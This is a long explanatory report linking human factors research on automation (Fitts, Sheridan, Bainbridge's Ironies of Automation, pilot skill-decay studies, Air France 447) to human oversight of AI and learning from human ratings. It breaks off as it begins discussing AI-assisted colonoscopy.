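# Ironies of Automation: How Far Human Factors Research Anticipated the AI Oversight Problem

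## What do human factors researchers and AI oversight researchers study?

Human factors research, also known as ergonomics, studies how people work with machines and how to design machines and jobs to suit human abilities and limits. The field dates from the 1940s, and its classic subjects are pilots, air traffic controllers and power-plant control room staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) oversight research studies people who judge what an AI system produces, for instance whether a medical summary is accurate or whether a computer program does what its user asked for. It became a separate topic around 2016 among AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Both fields study people who are responsible for work that a machine has done.

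### Cockpits and control rooms

Human factors became a discipline during the Second World War, when armies needed huge numbers of people to operate new machines in conditions where a mistake could kill them. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that dates from the 1980s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020) recalls displays that crews could not read, working spaces too small for large operators and controls that small ones could not reach. Psychologists at Cambridge University were working on aircraft and tank equipment early in the war. The US Army Air Forces opened a psychology branch at Wright Field, their engineering centre in Ohio, in July 1945.

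Its chief, Paul Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, printed pilots' accounts of what went wrong. A cadet who had orders to jump if his aircraft was still spinning at 3,000 feet misread 13,000 feet as 3,000 and jumped. On a B-29 bomber bound for North Africa, engine one began to backfire, and the flight engineer hurriedly cut engine four instead. The engineer on a B-29 sat facing backwards, so engine one was on his right while its control was on his left.

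Fitts attributed both cases to the altimeter and the control panel rather than to carelessness. Psychologists had until then mostly selected and trained people to suit existing machines, but he wanted engineers to fit the machine to the person. He argued that small design changes often improved performance more than months of intensive training or careful selection of operators.

According to Sheridan, commercial aviation was probably the first industry to take human factors seriously, and the nuclear industry did so only after the accident at Three Mile Island. In the 1940s, engineers began to describe the human operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for machines. By about 1970, this approach had spread to tasks ranging from flying helicopters to controlling large chemical plants. Running such a plant is an example of process control, in which operators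 keep a continuous physical process within limits and see it mainly through instruments. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process control operators whom designers expect to take over from automatic equipment in abnormal conditions.

### From doing to supervising

Wartime researchers worked on fitting controls and dials to a pilot who flew the plane by hand. Automation then changed the operator's job, and Sheridan traces the change through six stages. A person first does the task by hand, then through displays and controls, and then with a computer that tidies up the displays and carries out short sequences of commands. In the fourth stage, the computer has its own sensors and can correct its own actions for short periods. In the fifth, it does this at a distance from the operator, and in the sixth, one person looks after several such machines at once.

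The later stages are called supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan compares the operator to a boss with a human subordinate.

In the late 1970s, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing a robot arm for undersea work that shows the arrangement on a small scale. The operator guided the arm once through taking a nut off a bolt. The computer recorded the positions, along with a rule to pull on the nut and turn it again if the resistance exceeded a set force, which meant the nut was still on. One button then started the whole sequence. The operator watched and could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because the arm had moved in the meantime, the position of the operator's handle no longer matched the arm's, and the system needed a separate takeover state to deal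 with the mismatch.

Sheridan lists the tasks that remain for the person: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, detecting and diagnosing failures, taking over when necessary and learning from experience. If the machine works well, the person spends most of the time monitoring. With the autopilot on, for example, a pilot checks that it is keeping the wings level instead of doing so by hand, and has to follow both the aircraft and the automation flying it.

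Some researchers distrusted this job from the start. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possible designs for future air traffic control: a system with no operators, an automatic system monitored by people, a system in which people perform certain critical functions and semi-automatic machinery does the rest, and a system in which people stay in charge with help from better displays and computers.

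Fitts and colleagues worried that people would be poor monitors of machines. A controller who has to step in during an emergency must understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it, and so must stay alert throughout. But they thought watching a machine that rarely needs help was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping anyone alert. They proposed that machines instead monitor people and block dangerous mistakes. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and relying mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Fitts and colleagues presented the claim that people monitor poorly as a hypothesis, and asked for tests of it in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

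### Dividing the work

The same 1951 report contains what later researchers call the Fitts list, a comparison of what people and machines each do best. The list is paraphrased below.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
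| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means engineers should automate whatever is in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues hedged it more than many of their readers did, and said they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. Much of the left-hand column has since moved to the right. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that machine learning had already given computers a form of inductive reasoning. They still defended the list as a rough but sound description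 of how engineers decide what to automate. By 1962, Fitts himself thought he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, made a more damaging criticism of the list than its age. He argued that giving a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated, rather than simply cancelling a weakness. A two-column list cannot represent this, because it treats the person's abilities as fixed whatever the machine does. The objection is fair to the list but less fair to the report that contains it, because in the same chapter Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand.

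The list also lends itself to a yes-or-no answer for each task. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten "levels of automation", from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not. They were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles for work at depths where divers were reaching their limits, at a time when fully autonomous robots did not yet exist.

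At level 6, in the condensed wording reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At level 5, the computer waits for approval, so a distracted operator delays the action instead of letting it go ahead.

Johnson and colleagues think that designers have relied too much on the scale. The original table described a single decision, but later users applied it to whole systems. The levels also don't reliably indicate who is in charge. For example, a computer that only narrows the choice to a few options is low on the scale, at level 3. But if the person has no other way to find out what the options are, the computer may have already made most of the decision.

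### How an AI model learns from human ratings

That last situation resembles the position of someone who rates an AI model's answers and sees only the answers the model has offered. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful or truthful, since plenty of that writing is neither. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its work, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

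In its standard form, the method has three steps. The language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then score the language model's new answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is needed because people could not rate every answer the language model produces in training.

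The usual formula for fitting the scores is short:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the scores are equal, there is an even chance that the rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point and 88 per cent if it leads by 2. The scores summarise what raters chose, and the formula does not include whether A is true, safe or what the user needed.

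The quality of the ratings therefore matters, but errors that most raters share do far more harm than random slips. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and random slips lead them to pick the wrong one three times in ten. The correct answer still scores about 0.85 points higher, and the model moves in the right direction. Now suppose the wrong answer is confident and well written, its mistake is hard to spot, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it. The wrong answer now scores about 0.4 points higher, so training pushes the model to write more answers of that kind. Collecting more ratings from the same people will not help, because it only makes the estimate of their preference more exact.

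An evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's output, in training or in use. The training signal is the set of ratings or rewards the system learns from. Some of it comes from people, but developers also reward models for programs that pass automatic tests, mathematical answers that match a known solution, and output that another AI model approves. Someone still has to choose those tests and decide whether the other model's approval is reliable. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of evaluating work when no reliable test exists and there is too much of it, or it is too difficult, for people to check unaided.

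### Oversight in training and oversight in use

Evaluators help shape an AI system during training, whereas people who oversee a finished system try to catch its errors before they do harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight in the second sense, as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

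Gaube and colleagues' simplest example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. The radiologist must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which, for example, a designer follows the system's performance over many cases and eventually uses the findings to retrain it. A single click can be part of both. When a user marks a chatbot's answer as bad, the user rejects that answer, and the developer may add the mark to the data for the next model.

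The distinction matters because a missed error has different consequences in the two settings. A radiologist who overlooks a mistake in a report may harm that patient, but does not make the AI system worse. An evaluator who prefers a mistaken answer during training helps teach the model that mistake, and if other evaluators share the preference, the mistake can appear in every copy of the model and in conversations that none of them will see. The pilots and plant operators in the older literature were nearly always in the radiologist's position. A pilot who overrode a conventional autopilot changed the course of that flight, but not how the autopilot would work on later ones.

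Human factors findings may therefore apply well to the person who checks a finished AI system and less well, or in an altered form, to the person whose ratings train one. How closely does the operator's problem of supervising automation match the evaluator's problem of supervising AI? If the match is close, why do researchers in the two fields so seldom cite each other?

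## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied how the operators of industrial plants think. Her five-page paper in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal, contains no new experiment. Her argument concerns what happens to the operator's job when engineers automate most of a process and leave the rest to a person. She bases some steps on other people's studies and some on her own earlier research, but she bases several of the best-known steps on reasoning alone.

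She begins by defining an irony as a set of circumstances that turns out the opposite of what one would expect, and a paradox as a statement that sounds absurd but may be true. Her paradox, taken from a 1975 conference paper by Bibby and colleagues, is that automated systems are still systems of people and machines, since even a highly automated electricity network needs people to supervise, adjust and repair it. Her irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) replace her "may be" with "would be", which makes the claim stronger.

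### The tasks designers leave behind

Bainbridge argues that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She thinks designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and believe they should design them out of the system. She has no figures on designers' errors. People who had collected some were reluctant to publish them, because staff report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

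Bainbridge also objected that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator every task the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

A 1979 accident shows how this can go wrong. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), which Bainbridge cites several times, describes a twin-engine propeller airliner with a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine after take-off. When the device sensed that an engine had lost power, it turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. Shortly after take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew still had to secure that engine and climb away on the left one. They shut down the working left engine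 instead, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, with loss of life.

### Taking over by hand

An operator in an automated plant has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies, collected in a 1974 book, in which operators moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the process swing back and forth around the target.

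Bainbridge next claims, without a citation, that physical skills deteriorate when they are not used. She infers that a formerly experienced operator who has been watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator has to make a change and wait to see the effect. If the reading then looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was poor. Correcting poor adjustments adds to the work. Because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

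The evidence for skill loss was weaker in 1983 than Bainbridge's wording suggests. Wiener and Curry reported that trainers had noticed it in pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment. But the two knew of no accident or incident in which it had been cited as a factor, and they listed how quickly manual skills fade as an open question.

A later accident at sea closely resembles her description. Strauch's 2018 tribute, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander. They raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the problem worse, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate switched to manual steering, but his corrections made them larger. The ship heeled to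 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Strauch presents this as almost exactly what Bainbridge predicted, and the oscillation matches her prediction. But he gives no evidence that the mate had once steered well and lost the skill. The mate did not know what settings the captains had chosen, so the case is better evidence for Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis.

### Working out what is wrong

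Operators diagnose faults partly from long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they also use to invent a response to an unusual fault. Bainbridge sees two problems for operators who mostly watch. First, people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and she asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have not thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so operators will not retain classroom theory without practice. She cites no study for either point.

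This raises a worry about later generations of operators, which Bainbridge reports as "some concern" rather than as a finding. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run such plants by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have had the chance to acquire those skills. If the worry is right, a plant's early safety record is a poor guide to its later one, because the record will look good as long as the former manual operators are still at work.

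The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge's own research from 1975 suggested that operators keep predictions and decisions in their heads, such as what the process is about to do and what they will do next, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

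### The impossible task

Monitoring is difficult even for an operator who only has to watch and call a supervisor, and the supervisor's skills fade too. Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible".

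Applying Mackworth's experiments to a control room is a big step. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance research dealt mainly with perception, such as noticing a light, whereas real monitoring often takes some reasoning. Their example is a pilot 100 miles from the destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. The flight needs another 50 gallons, but the tanks hold only 40. No single instrument shows the problem, so the pilot has to calculate it. Wiener and Curry left open whether performance at this kind of monitoring also falls with time.

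Bainbridge's "impossible task" argument does not depend on attention at all. It would apply to an operator who never got tired:

1. Engineers use a computer for certain decisions because human judgement and intuition are not good enough for them.
2. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately.
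3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable.
5. But this relies on human judgement, which was the reason for using a computer in the first place. If the two disagree, the operator has no good reason to trust either one.

Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". She cites no study here, so the argument depends entirely on its premises.

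Bainbridge's argument combines a problem of speed with a problem of ability. Slowing the process down, or recording it for someone to check later, can solve the first problem, but extra time does not help an operator whose judgement is inadequate. The second problem depends on the condition that the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate, which is not always the reason. Wiener and Curry list cost among the main reasons for automating cockpits, and mention an analysis in which a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise one airline's profits by 23 per cent. A pilot whose airline automates to save fuel may still be a good judge of what the computer does.

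The argument also assumes that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it, which is often false. For example, an airliner's yaw damper stops the aircraft from swaying and rolling by making corrections faster than a pilot could. A pilot would still notice the swaying if the damper stopped working. The argument is strongest where the results of a decision appear late or don't show whether the decision was good.

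High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within a fraction of a second, is an extreme case of the problem of speed. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) apply Bainbridge's ironies to it in *Flying by the seat of their pants*. A person takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound, and the fastest trades took about 10 microseconds, so a program could make 15,000 to 20,000 trades in a row before a trader reacted.

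In Baxter and Cartlidge's most expensive example, though, people had plenty of time to react. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using a new program and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The cause is still in doubt. In the analysis they find most convincing, the firm had accidentally released a test program onto the live market, and the traders did not know anything was wrong because the program gave no information about profit or loss.

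### Alarms on alarms, and failures that stay hidden

If people cannot watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it. Bainbridge then asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working. Operators won't, because they stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Showing the correct values on a screen doesn't solve it either, because operators will not watch the screen if failures are very rare, and a computer that can work out the correct values could compare them with the actual readings itself. She accepts that a plant may need "alarms on alarms", but the same question applies to each added layer.

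Extra layers can still be worth having despite the regress. If two alarms each fail independently in one of every thousand emergencies, both will fail in only one in a million. In 1974 the US Congress required an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Wiener and Curry credit it with a dramatic fall in such accidents, though pilots complained about its false alarms. But extra alarms also add clutter. Wiener and Curry report 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747, and a single fault could set off many of them.

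Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. The readings stay normal until the system cannot correct any further, and by then the process may be beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered and landed safely in San Francisco, but investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly.

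Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements in the variables they control and to "fail obviously". Versions of the Fitts list count it as a human strength that people's performance declines gradually, but she considered this a defect in a machine that someone has to monitor. She cites Wiener and Curry, who describe a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently over the Atlantic that the aircraft fell from 36,000 feet to 6,000 before the crew recovered it.

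She also argues that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and work at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace the steps back to where the disagreement starts. This would solve the problem of speed, but it would sacrifice some of the performance that justified installing the computer. It would help less with the problem of ability, because a person can follow every step of a decision and still not know whether it was right.

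### What Bainbridge recommended

Her advice on emergencies depends on how fast the process can fail and what it costs to stop.

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can run for several minutes while someone thinks | A person can work out what is happening and shut it down |
| The operator has less time than that | Practise responses on a realistic simulator until they are automatic, and let the machine do whatever a person cannot do in time |
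| Failure takes seconds and comes without warning | Install a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs; if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the plant |

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if managers found this laughable. Some operators already took manual control without being asked. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual, and Wiener and Curry had noticed that many pilots regularly turned off the autopilot to stay in practice.

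Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not apply.

Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Citing a talk at a 1980 symposium, she also mentioned a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, since the operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

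The last part of the paper is about computers that help operators decide instead of replacing them, and the evidence on these was mixed. In a 1981 study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn little from a display they could take in without effort, because memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

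Bainbridge writes that "perhaps the final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. This follows from her claims about skill, but she gives no cost figures. Companies would have to spend the most on preparing for the events they see least often. Strauch notes that training earns no revenue, and that companies have little financial reason to provide more than regulators require.

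### What others had asked, and what they later found unresolved

Wiener and Curry had raised many of these issues three years earlier. They wrote that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit function, but whether they should, and suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone past the best level. They were also more cautious than Bainbridge. They listed questions for research, such as whether people detect failures better when controlling a system or only watching it, and whether regular practice can prevent skill loss. Bainbridge answered several of these questions by argument.

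Bainbridge's paper became much better known than Wiener and Curry's. In November 2016, Strauch found 1,800 works citing hers on Google Scholar and 564 citing theirs. He suggests this was because her argument applied to all kinds of industry, while theirs was about aviation, and because readers may have been more receptive by 1983. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had led to calls to remove operators altogether.

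Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the ironies in case studies from three fields. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also found a new irony in cloud computing, where companies rent computing power over the internet. Renting is so cheap that developers can bypass their company's procedures, which can make their systems less dependable. Because the researchers relied on published or reported cases, they could not say how common these problems were.

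Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, found crews repeating the same mistake over about 30 years. In New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, pilots left their airspeed to an automatic system and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The equipment had malfunctioned in the first two accidents. In San Francisco it worked as designed, but it had stopped controlling the speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand, and Boeing had not told airlines that this could happen. The airline also discouraged even occasional manual flying.

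Strauch adds the irony that automation can hide a lack of skill that was there from the start. One captain had passed two qualifying flight tests only on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly his approaches. In 1994, while approaching Columbus, Ohio, with no view outside, he let the aircraft slow until it stalled and crashed. Another irony is that designers add functions faster than companies train people to use them. A 2013 review by the US aviation regulator found that pilots often taught themselves on ordinary flights.

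He does not expect anyone to resolve the ironies soon. No developer can guarantee a system without faults, so the public will keep demanding that a person be in charge, and that person will face the problems Bainbridge described. He says researchers still need to find out how to keep operators skilled and alert while they use automation, and how to display information so that operators can quickly find the cause when several alarms go off at once.

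Accident reports can show that these problems occur, but not how often, because they seldom cover operators who take over successfully. Accidents have also become rarer. Strauch notes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983, but when he wrote, the two most recent fatal ones had been in 2009 and 2013. He partly credits better equipment, including automatic warnings. The decline is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, since she claimed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, not that it makes accidents more common overall.

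Hollnagel and Dekker think Bainbridge did not explicitly discuss the assumption behind the Fitts list, that a machine can simply replace a person at a task. She came close, since she thought the list ignored how people and computers work together. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that the human variability that designers try to remove is what makes their systems work. One of their examples is a 1996 study of anaesthetists who received a new patient monitor for heart surgery. Before every operation, the staff went through an elaborate routine of their own to rearrange its display into what they came to call the "normal" screen, which let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

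## Do people lose skills when a machine takes over the task?

Since Bainbridge claimed that unused skills deteriorate, researchers have tested airline pilots without their automation and, more recently, doctors and programmers without their AI. Most found some weakness, but its severity varied greatly with the kind of skill. Some of the people they tested may never have had the skill.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It is easy to confuse with a gap in training, because either can leave an operator helpless in an emergency. Researchers need people who once did the task well to show decay, and preferably a record of how well they did it. To show that a machine keeps people from learning, they need to compare beginners who use the machine with beginners who don't.

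### How often does an operator get to practise?

Suppose a system fails on average once every 10,000 operating hours, and an operator works 1,800 hours a year. The operator will see a failure about once every five and a half years, or about seven times in a 40-year career. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the average gap grows to more than 55 years. Assuming failures occur at random, almost half of all operators will retire without seeing one, and about a third will see exactly one.

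This doesn't make the more reliable system more dangerous overall. Take 1,000 such operators, who together meet 180 failures a year with the old system and 18 with the new one. If operators in good practice mishandle 5 per cent of failures, the old system leads to nine accidents a year. If operators of the new system are so out of practice that they mishandle 40 per cent, it leads to about seven. But a safety engineer who assumed that operators would stay as good as before would have expected only about one.

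The 5 and 40 per cent figures are invented. The real ones depend on how fast a skill fades and on what other practice operators get, such as simulator sessions or manual flying on a quiet day.

### Flying by hand and keeping track

An older experiment had suggested that mental skills would suffer most. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots they had trained to fly on instruments and then kept from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

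Airline pilots are still in the cockpit while the automation flies, though, and they could stay in practice by working out for themselves what it should do next. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well the skills of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots had lasted, using a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand on the basic instruments. Eleven still practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off, but only two also turned off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.

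Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The researchers counted an error if the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if the needle that shows the course reached the end of its scale. During the arrival, with the autopilot and flight director both off, pilots left the assigned course in only 1 of 48 cases. They failed to hold 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 when the automation flew. They had more trouble in the busy missed approach, where they failed to hold 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but mostly intact.

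The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Only one of the 16 completed the three phases without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

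The pilots still knew how to work the older equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. But they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Casner told the science news service Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also broke three instruments, having secretly turned off the system that would have warned the pilots.

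| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed display was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but they were worse at finding the cause and at avoiding further problems while they looked for it. In the airspeed case, half of the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling faults at their airline did no better than the others, possibly because that practice covered only a few familiar failures.

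These results fit Bainbridge's argument that an operator's knowledge fades without use, but they don't show that the pilots' skills declined, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. There was also no comparison group of pilots who still navigated the old way. Diagnosing a faulty altimeter may be harder than holding a course, even for someone in good practice.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in performance. The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following along when the computer was flying, and so had lost the habit of doing the work themselves. But the study had 16 volunteers, and it is just as possible that pilots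 who were already weaker at navigation found it harder to keep their minds on it.

### Does recent practice make the difference?

A stronger test of skill decay compares pilots with similar training but different amounts of recent practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots for the experiment as part of their normal duties, because good pilots are more likely to volunteer for a test of flying skill. Volunteers replaced two captains who fell ill.

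During a simulated night flight to Munich, the autopilot failed and each pilot had to land by hand without the flight director. Seven of the 27 captains strayed further from the ideal path than their licence allows, compared with 2 of the 30 first officers. The captains were 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, so the difference could have several causes.

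*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated some of these factors in a larger study. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots flew worse. If age or rank were the main cause, short-haul captains should have flown about as badly as long-haul captains. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

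This is good evidence that hand-flying skills fade without practice, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause, because long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot. In a 1995 simulator study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots who were not.

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying mostly intact, partly because they used a looser standard than the Munich study. They counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the Munich pilots failed as soon as they were more than one mark off. A pilot could lose a good deal of precision and still pass the looser test. In Gillen (2010), *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments and fell below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck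 and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also rated their own skills higher than their flying justified. If this is common, asking operators whether they are still in practice will not identify those who are out of practice.

### Air France 447

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as a prominent sign that pilots lack manual flying skills. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, describes the sequence of events.

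The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, and two copilots remained. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. The copilot who was flying destabilised the aircraft with inappropriate control inputs. Neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The copilot who was not flying noticed late that the aircraft was leaving its flight path, and the correction that followed was too small.

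The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was in a stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The crew never diagnosed the stall, although a warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's summary, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14, less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed.

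The accident closely matches Bainbridge's account of a bad takeover. The automation disconnected when the instruments were least reliable, and the crew had to find the cause while flying by hand. Casner and colleagues later gave their pilots a very similar fault, and nearly all of them also let the aircraft get close to a stall. Unlike the Air France crew, 15 of the 16 worked out what was wrong.

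But the accident is poor evidence that automation had eroded a skill. AVweb reports that neither copilot had any training in hand-flying the aircraft at high altitude, so they could not have lost a skill they had never learned. Hand-flying ordinary approaches, as short-haul pilots do, might not have taught it either, because an aircraft needs more delicate handling at cruising altitude. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, quotes the report as attributing the pilot's excessive inputs to the "startle effect and the emotional shock" of losing the autopilot, amplified by the lack of training.

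Automation still plays a part in this explanation. An airline has little reason to teach pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet if the autopilot nearly always flies the plane at that altitude.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known recent evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through a patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

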